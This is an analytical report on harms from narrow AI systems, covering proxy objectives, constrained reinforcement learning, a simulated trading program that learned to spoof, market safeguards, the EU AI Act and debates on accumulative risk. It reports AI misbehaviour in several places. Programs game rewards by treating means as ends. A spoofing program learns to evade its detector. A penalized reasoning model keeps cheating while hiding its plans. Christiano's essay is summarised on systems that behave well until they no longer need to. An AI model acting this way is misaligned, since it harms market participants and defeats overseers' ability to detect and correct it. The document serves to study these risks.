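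The theorem covers much worse outcomes. Under two conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true value down to or below any given level, however low. First, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given true value must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

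Many narrow systems don't meet these conditions. Drivers stop taking a shortcut once it is as slow as the alternatives, which limits how crowded a planner can make a side street. Omitted attributes also don't always compete with the proxy, since some quick roads are also safe. The theorem is therefore better evidence that omissions can do real harm than that every narrow system with an incomplete objective leads to disaster. A trading program with borrowed money and no loss limit comes closer to meeting the conditions.

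Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the system to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They admit this is hard, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. The second is for people to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. The manufacturer of the health score had time to change what it predicted because the harm built up slowly, whereas the Flash Crash lasted only a few minutes, too short for anyone to revise an objective.

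Revisions can introduce new errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a program that receives a reward of M for reaching its goal, then has to wait a long time before it can earn any more. If its designers also give it M/20 per period for being at a useful intermediate step, and the wait is much longer than 20 periods, the program earns the most by staying at that step and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a small reward for each diagnostic test could lead a hospital's scheduling program to fill the day with tests and neglect treatment.

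### Whether learning systems keep to their limits

The route planner in the example can check every route against its limit before choosing one. A program that learns by trial and error often has to break a limit to discover where it is. The usual training method adjusts the penalty weight as it goes:

new w = max(0, old w + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the program may break the limit while the weight is still adjusting. A weight that stays too low allows violations to continue, and one that is too high makes the program too cautious to be useful.

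Violations can be very common during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares ways of updating the weight on simulated driving tasks. On one task, the standard method broke the limit about 90% of the time during training, compared with about 50% for a new method borrowed from control engineering. On another task, the new method reduced the figure from 47% to 21%. Even 21% would be alarming for a program that learned on live traffic.

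More training doesn't always solve the problem. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested three constrained methods in a simulated motor race with a cost limit of 25. After a million training steps, all three kept to the limit on the easiest level. On the next level, every run exceeded it, with average costs of 45 to 133 depending on the method. On the hardest level, one run in three stayed within the limit for each method. None of the programs completed a single stage of the route, so a low cost could just mean the car hadn't got far.

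Industrial planning is closer to the systems this report covers. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine simulated planning problems, including running power stations, managing supply chains and blending fuels. Constrained learning handled some of them, but others exposed what the researchers call fundamental limitations.

The power problems also show how much depends on how designers classify a harm. In the simulation where a program switches generators on and off, unmet demand for electricity is a penalty within the reward, so the program may accept a shortage to save money. In the simulation where a program plans new power stations, unmet demand counts towards the constrained cost, which the program must keep within a limit. Both choices are defensible.

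All these results come from simulations, and a company could train for longer or use a better method. Even so, including a limit in training doesn't guarantee that the finished program will respect it. A separate filter that blocks forbidden actions is more reliable when the limit is easy to calculate, such as a maximum order size. According to the textbook, if the filter replaces an action, the program must learn from the replacement, or it will credit the results to an action it never took.

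### A trading program that learned to spoof

Some rules are hard to express as numerical limits. One is the ban on spoofing, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty. Traders may place orders and later cancel them, but it is illegal to place an order intending to cancel it.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a program rewarded only for profit would learn to spoof, which means placing fake orders to mislead other traders. He used a simulated market with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted short-term price moves from the orders waiting in the market. Fake orders can fool the fast traders, who treat waiting orders as a sign of demand.

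Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares and then placed more buy orders just below the best price. When other traders responded by bidding the price up, it sold its shares and cancelled the waiting orders. He used this program's behaviour to train a detector on sequences of twenty actions. He held back a fifth of about 2.6 million simulated sequences for testing. In that test, the detector missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 others.

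He then replaced the handwritten spoofer with a Q-learning program. It could buy at once, place a slightly lower bid, sell, cancel its orders, replace them or do nothing. Its reward was its profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. It learned to spoof, although nothing in its training referred to spoofing.

To discourage this, Byrd tried two uses of the detector, whose output Θ runs from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1. In one version, he reduced the reward for a profitable sale:

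r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

With Θ at 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as $10. In the other version, he left the reward unchanged but made the program less likely to choose an action that would make its recent behaviour look like spoofing. He also tested a program that could only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing, so it had no orders to cancel.

| Program | Average daily profit | Average detector output | Average daily loss of a fast trader |
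|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Profit only | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Reduced chance of suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

(The losses exclude the fast trader closest to the exchange, which did better than the others.)

The guidance cut the program's spoofing profit by about two-thirds, and removing its ability to cancel orders cut it by more than 99%. Removing cancellation is a hard constraint, whereas both kinds of guidance work like penalties. With Θ at 0.9, for example, spoofing still pays if it earns more than ten times as much as honest trading.

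Byrd concludes that the guided programs made good profits without learning to spoof, but the other traders' losses give some reason for doubt. A typical fast trader lost nearly fifty times as much with a guided program in the market as with the program that couldn't cancel orders. A handwritten honest strategy earned only $517 a day, so honest trading doesn't easily explain a profit of $20,000. The guided programs may have found better legitimate strategies or forms of spoofing that the detector didn't recognize. Byrd can't tell which from the experiment, because he equates spoofing with a high detector output. He acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognizes.

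Evasion of this kind is possible in principle. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as market making, the legitimate business of offering to buy and sell. The researchers deliberately trained the spoofer against a detector, so the result shows that a program can learn this evasion but not how often one would learn it by accident.

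It is also unclear how easily programs would discover manipulation in real markets. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) treats this as an open question and identifies one possible source of manipulation, prices that don't respond in proportion to the size of the trades. If ten small purchases raise a price more than one large sale of the same total size lowers it, a program can profit by buying slowly and selling all at once.

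### Training on the regulator's rule book

Hall suggested a more general remedy for Flo, his imagined program that profits from other traders' behaviour. Regulators or trading venues could require that its training include their rule book. He took the idea from a method that Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. He wasn't sure that a legal requirement was necessary, because human managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. Each firm would have to fit the rules to its own model, correct any behaviour that differed from what the regulators intended, and repeat the training so that the model kept what it had learned.

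Training a system to follow the law would suit language models better than most trading programs. A program that turns prices into orders can't read a rule book, so somebody has to translate each rule into a reward, a detector or a forbidden action. The wording of the law makes this harder. As Byrd notes, the American ban on spoofing depends on intent, and the regulator's guidance excludes reckless trading. A program that discovered spoofing by accident might therefore not break the rule. Training it to follow the letter of the law would then achieve little, and the firm would have to train it to avoid the effects the law is meant to prevent.

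Hall worried that a model might learn "just not getting caught" instead of compliance. He was thinking partly of deception, but a narrow program could learn to avoid detection without it. Suppose that manipulation earns $50,000 each time, a detector catches it 10% of the time, and the penalty is $400,000. The average penalty is $40,000, so manipulation still earns $10,000 on average. If the detector catches some forms of manipulation less often than others, training will favour those forms because they earn more, even if the program has no representation of a regulator.

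In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported something similar in a more general system. When they penalized a reasoning model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

A firm can test for this by checking the finished program with a second detector that wasn't used in training. It can also measure the effects on other traders, and such measurements raise the doubt about Byrd's guided programs. Hall wanted stress tests to look for a hidden tendency to amplify shocks. These tests matter more than whether the training included the rule book, since a program could complete that training and learn only what the detector penalizes.

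Hall also described a simpler approach, which he understood to be current practice. A firm can use deep learning to look for trading signals and trade on them with a conventional, more predictable program. The firm can inspect that program's rules directly, so it has much less need to teach regulations to a neural network.

### Which systems need what

Hard constraints matter most where a system acts directly and can do serious damage before anyone can revise its objective. Trading programs are the clearest case. Limits on order size, total holdings and losses are easy to calculate, and a separate filter can check them before each order goes out, so they work regardless of what the program has learned. Penalties also help with patterns, such as spoofing, that no simple limit captures. The same reasoning applies to flight controls such as Boeing's revised MCAS, whose limits don't require the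 software to represent the value of a life.

Risk scores mainly need a better objective. A quota for Black patients would have changed who received extra care, but the score would still have ranked patients within each group by cost instead of illness. Changing the prediction target to a more direct measure of health dealt with the cause.

Route planners need an objective that accounts for everyday side effects, such as traffic on steep or residential streets, and hard constraints that exclude closed roads and fire zones. Deciding how much weight to give each side effect is partly a political question, because drivers and residents want different things. An engineer who leaves side-street traffic out of the objective is also making that decision, because the omission gives it a weight of zero.

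Other systems need neither remedy. Epic's original sepsis model was designed to predict roughly the right outcome but often failed to, so it needed better predictions and testing at each hospital. An ethical constraint wouldn't have helped it find more patients with sepsis.

None of these products needs to reason about right and wrong. Moor's disaster-relief program is a better candidate for moral reasoning, because it might face conflicts between victims' needs that nobody had ranked in advance. But officials could set the priorities beforehand, as hospitals do with triage rules. A program that could settle unforeseen moral conflicts by itself would need a broad understanding of people and their circumstances, so it would no longer be narrow.

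## What outside limits and laws cover

Regulators of markets, medicine and aviation relied on outside controls, such as caps on order size, long before there were AI laws. Trading has an especially complete set of these controls.

### Before an order reaches the exchange

In the United States, an order to buy or sell shares must pass a broker's automatic checks before it reaches the market. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. Brokers with direct access to a market must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). The thresholds apply to the combined orders of each customer and of the broker itself, with finer limits for particular sectors or securities where appropriate (Code of Federal Regulations,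 2011).

The rule contains no dollar figures, so the protection depends on how well each broker chooses its own thresholds. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists common failings among firms. Some set unreasonable limits, had poor procedures for changing them during the day, or relied on several separate systems without considering their combined effect. For example, if a broker has 20 connections to exchanges and a $10 million limit on each, a fault that affects all 20 could send out $200 million of orders without exceeding any limit.

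The rule already applied in 2012, and the SEC brought its first case under it against Knight Capital, whose account limit couldn't block orders.

The rule also does little about an order that the customer can afford but the market can't absorb. SEC staff count the stability of the financial system among its purposes, but its financial controls limit the broker's own exposure. The mutual fund company that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010 could presumably pay for its trades, so a credit limit might well have let them through. (The rule covers securities, not futures.)

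The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, are more specific about the tools. Firms that use trading algorithms must have:

- price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market;
- maximum values and volumes for each order;
- a limit on the number of messages sent to a trading venue;
- a counter that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated person turns it back on.

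That last control would have been well suited to Knight's runaway program. Firms must also test their algorithms before use and have a kill switch that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, using a kill switch after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million instead of $460 million.

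These controls partly worked in a trading accident in London on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices briefly fell. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million. They found that it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it.

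### When the exchange stops trading

Once orders reach an American exchange, trading halts can stop them from pushing prices too far. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, gives the thresholds:

| Halt | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Limit up-limit down | A share's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for 5 minutes |
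| Market-wide, Level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 2 | It falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | It falls 20% at any time | Trading ends for the day |

For most large companies, the band is 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band doubles in width in the last 25 minutes of the day. The average moves with the price, so a sudden fall triggers a pause but a steady one does not. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above its current price, so the share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.

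A halt in one market can also push selling into another. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that some stock-index futures have price limits at the same 7%, 13% and 20% levels. Under MiFID II, European venues must be able to halt trading after a large price move, but there is no EU-wide halt like the American one.

### Whether halts calm a market

The official reason for trading halts is to give investors time to absorb information and make decisions, as Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, explains in IFLR's *PRIMER*. A pause also gives buyers time to return, which weakens the feedback between falling prices and further selling. The five-second pause that ended the fall in futures during the Flash Crash fits this explanation, although one case isn't enough to establish what would have happened without the pause.

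But people who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and so make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, showed in a 1994 model how it could increase volatility. Suppose that selling now means accepting a price 0.5% too low, while being stuck in a halt would cost 4%. If p is the probability of a halt, selling now is cheaper when

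p × 4% > 0.5%, or p > 12.5%

As prices approach the threshold, p rises above that level for more and more investors, and their selling raises it again.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new scheme paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5% and closed the market at 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the scheme's first day. On 7 January it fell by 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the scheme that night. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, so not all of the fall was due to the halts.

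Market-wide trading halts have a better record in the United States. According to *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide from the broker Moomoo, they took effect on one day before 2020, in October 1997, and on four days in March 2020. In 1997, prices fell so fast after trading resumed that a second halt closed the market about 25 minutes later. In March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, the index never fell the 13% needed to trigger a second halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were evaluating a system they had designed.

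The distance between thresholds may explain part of the difference. China left only two percentage points between a pause and a closed market, while the American scheme leaves 13 between Level 1 and Level 3. Halts can't remove a good reason to sell, so they seem most useful when prices fall suddenly without news. A few minutes may then be enough for buyers to notice the low prices.

### A market-wide kill switch for AI

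In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of controls aimed at AI itself. The Bank of England is considering whether it needs something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden also said that a human in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on simulations to find which design features lead AI agents to herd.

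This is still an idea for a future problem. Seers (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial firms were already using agentic AI, but Breeden said that trading firms mostly used it for lower-risk operational tasks. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) classifies the risk as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm has occurred yet.

A switch that stopped only AI traders would have to identify them. MiFID II requires firms to mark orders that come from algorithms, but the mark is the same for a learned model and a fixed rule. Stopping AI traders could also deepen a fall in prices if they were placing a large share of the buy orders. An ordinary trading halt avoids both problems by stopping everyone, though that includes traders who have done nothing wrong.

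American regulators are at an earlier stage. Three US banking regulators are asking banks how they limit, monitor and stop autonomous systems but have not yet imposed specific requirements, according to Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report. The proposed federal Kill Switch Act would require companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build a way to shut down their systems quickly, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). It wouldn't give an exchange any new control over a simple trading program.

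### Hospitals, aircraft and navigation apps

Medical regulators check many products before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, usually by comparing it with a similar product already on the market. It can also approve a plan for future updates, which lets the manufacturer change a model within agreed limits without a new review. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

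A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise doctors from FDA review, provided that the doctor can independently examine the basis for the advice. Epic's original sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorization. In 2022 the agency published guidance that treated software for time-critical conditions such as sepsis as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorized a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. Injury reports are also a weak check on risk scores, because when a score misses a patient, staff may see that the patient became ill but not that the score failed.

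Aviation has the strictest standard. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. Test flights alone can't demonstrate this, so certification depends on analysing the design, which is much harder for a learned model than for fixed rules.

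The original MCAS was approved despite this standard. Boeing overestimated how well pilots would cope with an MCAS malfunction, so it rated the malfunction as less severe than it was. Boeing employees acting on the regulator's behalf also did much of the certification work. Congress tightened oversight of such arrangements in 2020.

No regulator approves a consumer navigation app in this way before release. People who suffer harm can sue, as Philip Paxson's family did after he drove off a collapsed bridge. From December 2026, new EU product liability rules will explicitly cover software. They will help people who can connect an injury or damaged property to a defective product, but not a resident whose street has become noisy because thousands of drivers received accurate directions. A 2021 French climate law goes a little further by barring navigation services from *exclusively* favouring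 heavy use of secondary roads not meant for heavy traffic, a fairly easy condition to meet.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main rules for narrow systems to those it classes as "high-risk". Their providers must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and allow for human oversight. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because its use is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* gives the Medical Devices Regulation as an example of a law that requires such an assessment.

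Annex III includes credit scoring for individuals, and safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. It doesn't include trading. Infrastructure is included because a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*.

The infrastructure category looks much narrower in practice than this reason suggests. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, an infrastructure system counts only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm and its user is an organization that a member state has officially identified as critical. A program that adjusts traffic lights can therefore qualify, but one that only analyses traffic flow doesn't. A consumer route planner would almost certainly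 not qualify either, because it advises drivers rather than controlling the road.

The electricity examples show that this test can miss indirect harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes the example of a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that the program's errors could mislead market participants, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt supply. It still excludes the program because there is no direct link between it and the potential harm. Much of the harm from narrow systems is indirect, since it depends on how people and other programs respond to the output.

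Credit has a similar gap. A program that scores someone for a mortgage counts as high-risk because a wrong refusal could seriously affect that person's life. The Commission doesn't consider loans to investors against their existing shares an essential service, so a program that decides whether to make those loans doesn't count as high-risk. Excluding it is reasonable if the only concern is fairness to the borrower, but these loans also create the leverage that can turn a small fall in prices into a crash.

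The Commission is firmer about human involvement. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person to review its output. This seems right, given how readily people accept a machine's mistakes.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

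The new dates don't depend on when the remaining standards arrive, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But a system on the market before those dates is generally exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. A credit-scoring system that a lender adopts in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

### Laws for the largest models

California's SB 53 excludes narrow systems by design. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

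The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high in simulation needed about 850,000 rounds of training. Even at 1,000 operations a round, that is less than 10⁹ operations, or about 10¹⁷ times below California's threshold. Training compute is a rough proxy for how capable a general model is, but it has little to do with how much money or traffic a narrow program controls. If a bank builds a trading tool on a very large model, SB 53 applies to the model's developer, not to the bank's use of it.

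### Harm from many compliant systems

Most of these rules apply to one firm or one product at a time. If 200 funds are each allowed to sell $500 million of the same asset and their models respond to the same signal, they could sell $100 billion in total without any fund exceeding its limit. The earlier leverage example assumed that each $1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.05%, so the first round of selling would lower it by 5%.

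Competition law mainly prohibits agreements and coordination between firms, so it may not apply if separate pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating.

A few rules do cover the whole system. Market-wide trading halts depend on how far prices have fallen overall, regardless of who caused the fall. Grid operators must normally keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of their largest power station or line. Both rules protect against harm from unknown causes, but trading stops only after prices have fallen a long way, and the spare capacity may be too small if a shared fault disconnects many solar farms at once.

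| System | Main rule | Who checks | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | US Market Access Rule and trading halts; MiFID II in the EU | Firms and exchanges, then financial regulators | Similar selling by many firms within their limits, until it triggers a halt |
| Pricing software | Competition law | Competition authorities and courts | High prices that programs learn without any agreement |
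| Consumer route planner | Product liability and consumer law | Mostly courts, after an accident | Delay, noise and extra crashes from thousands of individually reasonable routes |
| Hospital risk score | Medical device law, if the score counts as a device | Device regulators or approved assessors; hospitals | Patients whom the same score misses at hundreds of sites |
| Personal credit score | EU AI Act from December 2027, plus lending law | Mostly the provider, then national authorities | People whom every lender rejects because the scores share an error |
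| Grid forecast | Reliability rules for grid operators | Operators and energy regulators | Many forecasts that are wrong in the same direction at once |
| Flight control software | Aircraft certification | Aviation regulators, partly through manufacturers' staff | Wrong assumptions about pilots that apply to a whole fleet |

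## The case for and against treating everyday systems as carriers of large-scale harm

Researchers disagree about how serious the harms that these rules don't prevent could become. Some expect everyday systems to cause large-scale harm, or to make society too fragile to survive other shocks. Others expect engineers, courts and regulators to manage the harms much as they have managed those from cars and electricity.

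### Accidents that complexity makes likely

The oldest of these arguments comes from the study of nuclear power. After examining the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a system has many interacting parts, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
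2. When the parts are tightly coupled, each failure sets off the next so quickly that operators have no time to work out what is happening.
3. Some systems have both features.
4. Such systems will therefore have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful their operators are.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers can test every part and still miss most combinations.

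A market full of trading programs has both the complex interactions and the tight coupling that Perrow describes. Hospital risk scores are much more loosely coupled, since a nurse usually has minutes or hours to question an alert. Perrow's argument therefore applies to some everyday systems far more than to others. It also counts against some safety devices, because they add parts that can interact with the rest of the system. During the Flash Crash, for example, when trading slowed on one exchange, orders moved to others.

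Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this pessimism by studying apparent exceptions such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did complex, fast-moving work with very few serious accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. Their findings expose a gap in Perrow's theory, which gives no accident rate, so "sooner or later" could mean once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

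But the Berkeley findings are more reassuring about hospitals and airlines than about trading. Nobody commands a whole market the way a captain commands an aircraft carrier. Trading firms can also change their programs whenever they like, while a carrier's crew practise on the same equipment for months.

### Harm that nobody in particular causes

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale AI risks first by whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology that did the harm. If there is no such group, it classes the risk as "diffusion of responsibility". Its real-world example is the Flash Crash.

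The argument is that systems from different makers can cause harm by interacting, but each maker has a reason to control only its own system. No one is then responsible for stopping that harm, so it can continue.

Critch and Russell describe a fictional algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants. People it rates badly can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. Police also use it to choose whom to investigate, so the arrests confirm its predictions.

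An accuracy test might not reveal the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two groups would behave identically in the same circumstances, and 2% of people with jobs and 6% of people without them are arrested each year. Because of a flaw in its data, the algorithm predicts arrest rates of 5% for group A and 2% for group B. Employers reject everyone with a predicted rate above 3%, so group A loses its jobs and its arrest rate rises to 6%, while group B's stays at 2%. The predictions now look fairly accurate, and retraining on the new data would widen the gap between them.

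This algorithm is narrow and makes no plans, so the story fits everyday products well. A second story in the same work fits them badly because it requires software and robots that can do almost any human job. In it, automated companies trade mostly with one another until they no longer need people, and eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The best reply is that a system with many creators can still have one operator. An exchange can halt trading, and a grid operator can keep spare capacity, without knowing whose program is at fault. This reply is weaker for hiring, which has no such operator. Critch and Russell propose a regulator for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and eventually institutions that could monitor how computer systems interact across the world. The second proposal would address the problem more directly, but it would also require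 companies to share a lot of information that they now keep secret.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slower kind of failure. In the first half of his essay, Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues from four premises:

1. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure easily over short periods.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so measurable goals become even easier to pursue than other goals.
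3. People can correct bad measures for a while, but the job eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning.
4. They then hand that job to automated systems, which also pursue something measurable.

He concludes that people could gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. For instance, a police force might reduce reported crimes instead of preventing crime, and might eventually do this by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.

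Competition strengthens the argument, because organizations with measurable goals may grow faster. If they start with half of all resources and grow by 5% a year while the rest grow by 3%, they will hold 72% after 50 years. If machine learning raised their growth to 13%, they would hold 99%. Several generations of politicians would have time to respond to the slower shift, so the danger depends heavily on how large the growth advantage becomes.

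Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, imagined a narrow program that controls a city's traffic lights and learns to minimize traffic jams. It keeps drivers moving in circles because moving cars don't count as part of a jam. He expected people to notice and correct most behavior of this kind, and a program limited to traffic lights couldn't stop them. He therefore thought the remaining divergence from what people want would be fairly minor.

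The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well until they no longer need to. This could end in a sudden chain of automation failures. He says this would differ from a normal accident mainly because it would leave people with powerful influence-seeking systems they probably couldn't remove. Such systems would need a detailed understanding of the world, which a route planner doesn't have.

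### What Ngo and Christiano disagreed about

In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote a post about risks from narrow, non-agentic AI in which he was highly sceptical of the first half of the essay. A police system that hid its failures from surveys and outwitted its critics would have to reason about many things over long periods. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be narrow, and that a system so general could also learn goals that are hard to measure. He also doubted the competitive pressure, because the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves and governments already regulate finance and health care heavily.

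Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to make any claim about narrowness or agency. The systems he had in mind understood the world in detail. They also pursued measurable objectives, but he considered that mostly separate from whether they were narrow or agentic.

Ngo then asked about Facebook's news feed, which he thought was non-agentic but weakly steered the future towards political polarization. Christiano didn't think it steered in any meaningful sense, and compared it to a toaster steering the world towards more toast. If a feed polarizes people, that is a side effect of showing posts that attract clicks, and a feed that attracted more clicks wouldn't necessarily polarize people more. He thought A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions of a product and keeps the one that scores better, was much closer to steering. If companies tested effects on more people over longer periods,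 the process would push the world towards whatever they measured.

Ngo removed the section from the Effective Altruism Forum version of his post, explaining that Christiano hadn't intended the argument to be about narrow, non-agentic AI. He left it in the Alignment Forum version, where the discussion had taken place, and said there that he was now much more sympathetic to the argument as he understood it.

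Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about whether people would catch a system that only appeared to do well. Developers need cheap feedback to train a system, but society can spend far more on checking a system in use. Ngo expected whole academic fields to study the effects of the most powerful AI systems, and thought this would expose many that had learned the wrong goal. Christiano expected developers to train their systems to do well on the expensive checks too. He thought a training set of 10,000 past one-year plans was quite realistic.

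The health score that predicted cost gives Ngo's side some support, since outside researchers found its error. But it was already in wide use by then, and it couldn't adapt to the researchers' test, whereas Christiano worried about systems that could.

Christiano's essay therefore supports a modest point about narrow systems, that a proxy can displace the goal it stands for. It does not predict that news feeds and route planners will take control of the future. Even for general systems, Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the half-controlled world of the essay would last, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to reverse things like click-maximizing feeds.

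### Small harms that weaken society

Accumulative harm, such as a small increase in road deaths, can be large without threatening civilization. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defends the stronger hypothesis that it could threaten civilization. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly causes ruin, with an "accumulative" one, in which many AI systems do moderate damage to the economy, politics and security. The damage in each area makes the others worse, and society becomes less able to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

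Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and cybercrime. A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Narrow commercial products would be only part of the cause. Trading algorithms help destabilize the markets, but the story also includes AI agents, engineered pathogens and a deliberate attack.

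A small model shows what the hypothesis requires. Let D be the accumulated damage, and suppose that society repairs this much of it each year:

repair = 0.2 × D × (1 − D/100)

Repair first rises with D, because there is more to fix. It falls once D passes 50, because the damage has spread to the institutions that do the repairing. Society can never repair more than 5 units a year.

| New damage each year | Total damage settles at | Sudden shock needed for collapse |
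|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 77 |
| 4 | 28 | 45 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 20 |
| More than 5 | never settles | none |

Increasing yearly damage from 4 to 4.8 units more than halves the largest shock that society can survive, although daily life may seem only somewhat worse. Both the numbers and the assumption that damage weakens repair are invented. If society instead repaired 20% of the damage every year, however bad things became, total damage would settle at 30 units even with 6 new units a year, and no shock would cause a collapse.

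Jedlička (2026) disputes that assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kasirzadeh considers feedback that makes risks worse but not feedback that holds them back. He argues that people organize, protest and change the law when a technology harms them, so a society is unlikely to slide towards collapse without serious opposition. The objection is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process allows for temporary recoveries. But she assumes, rather than demonstrates, that the overall trend is towards fragility. Jedlička still expects major social conflict, some of which could come from people's expectations about AI before the technology itself arrives.

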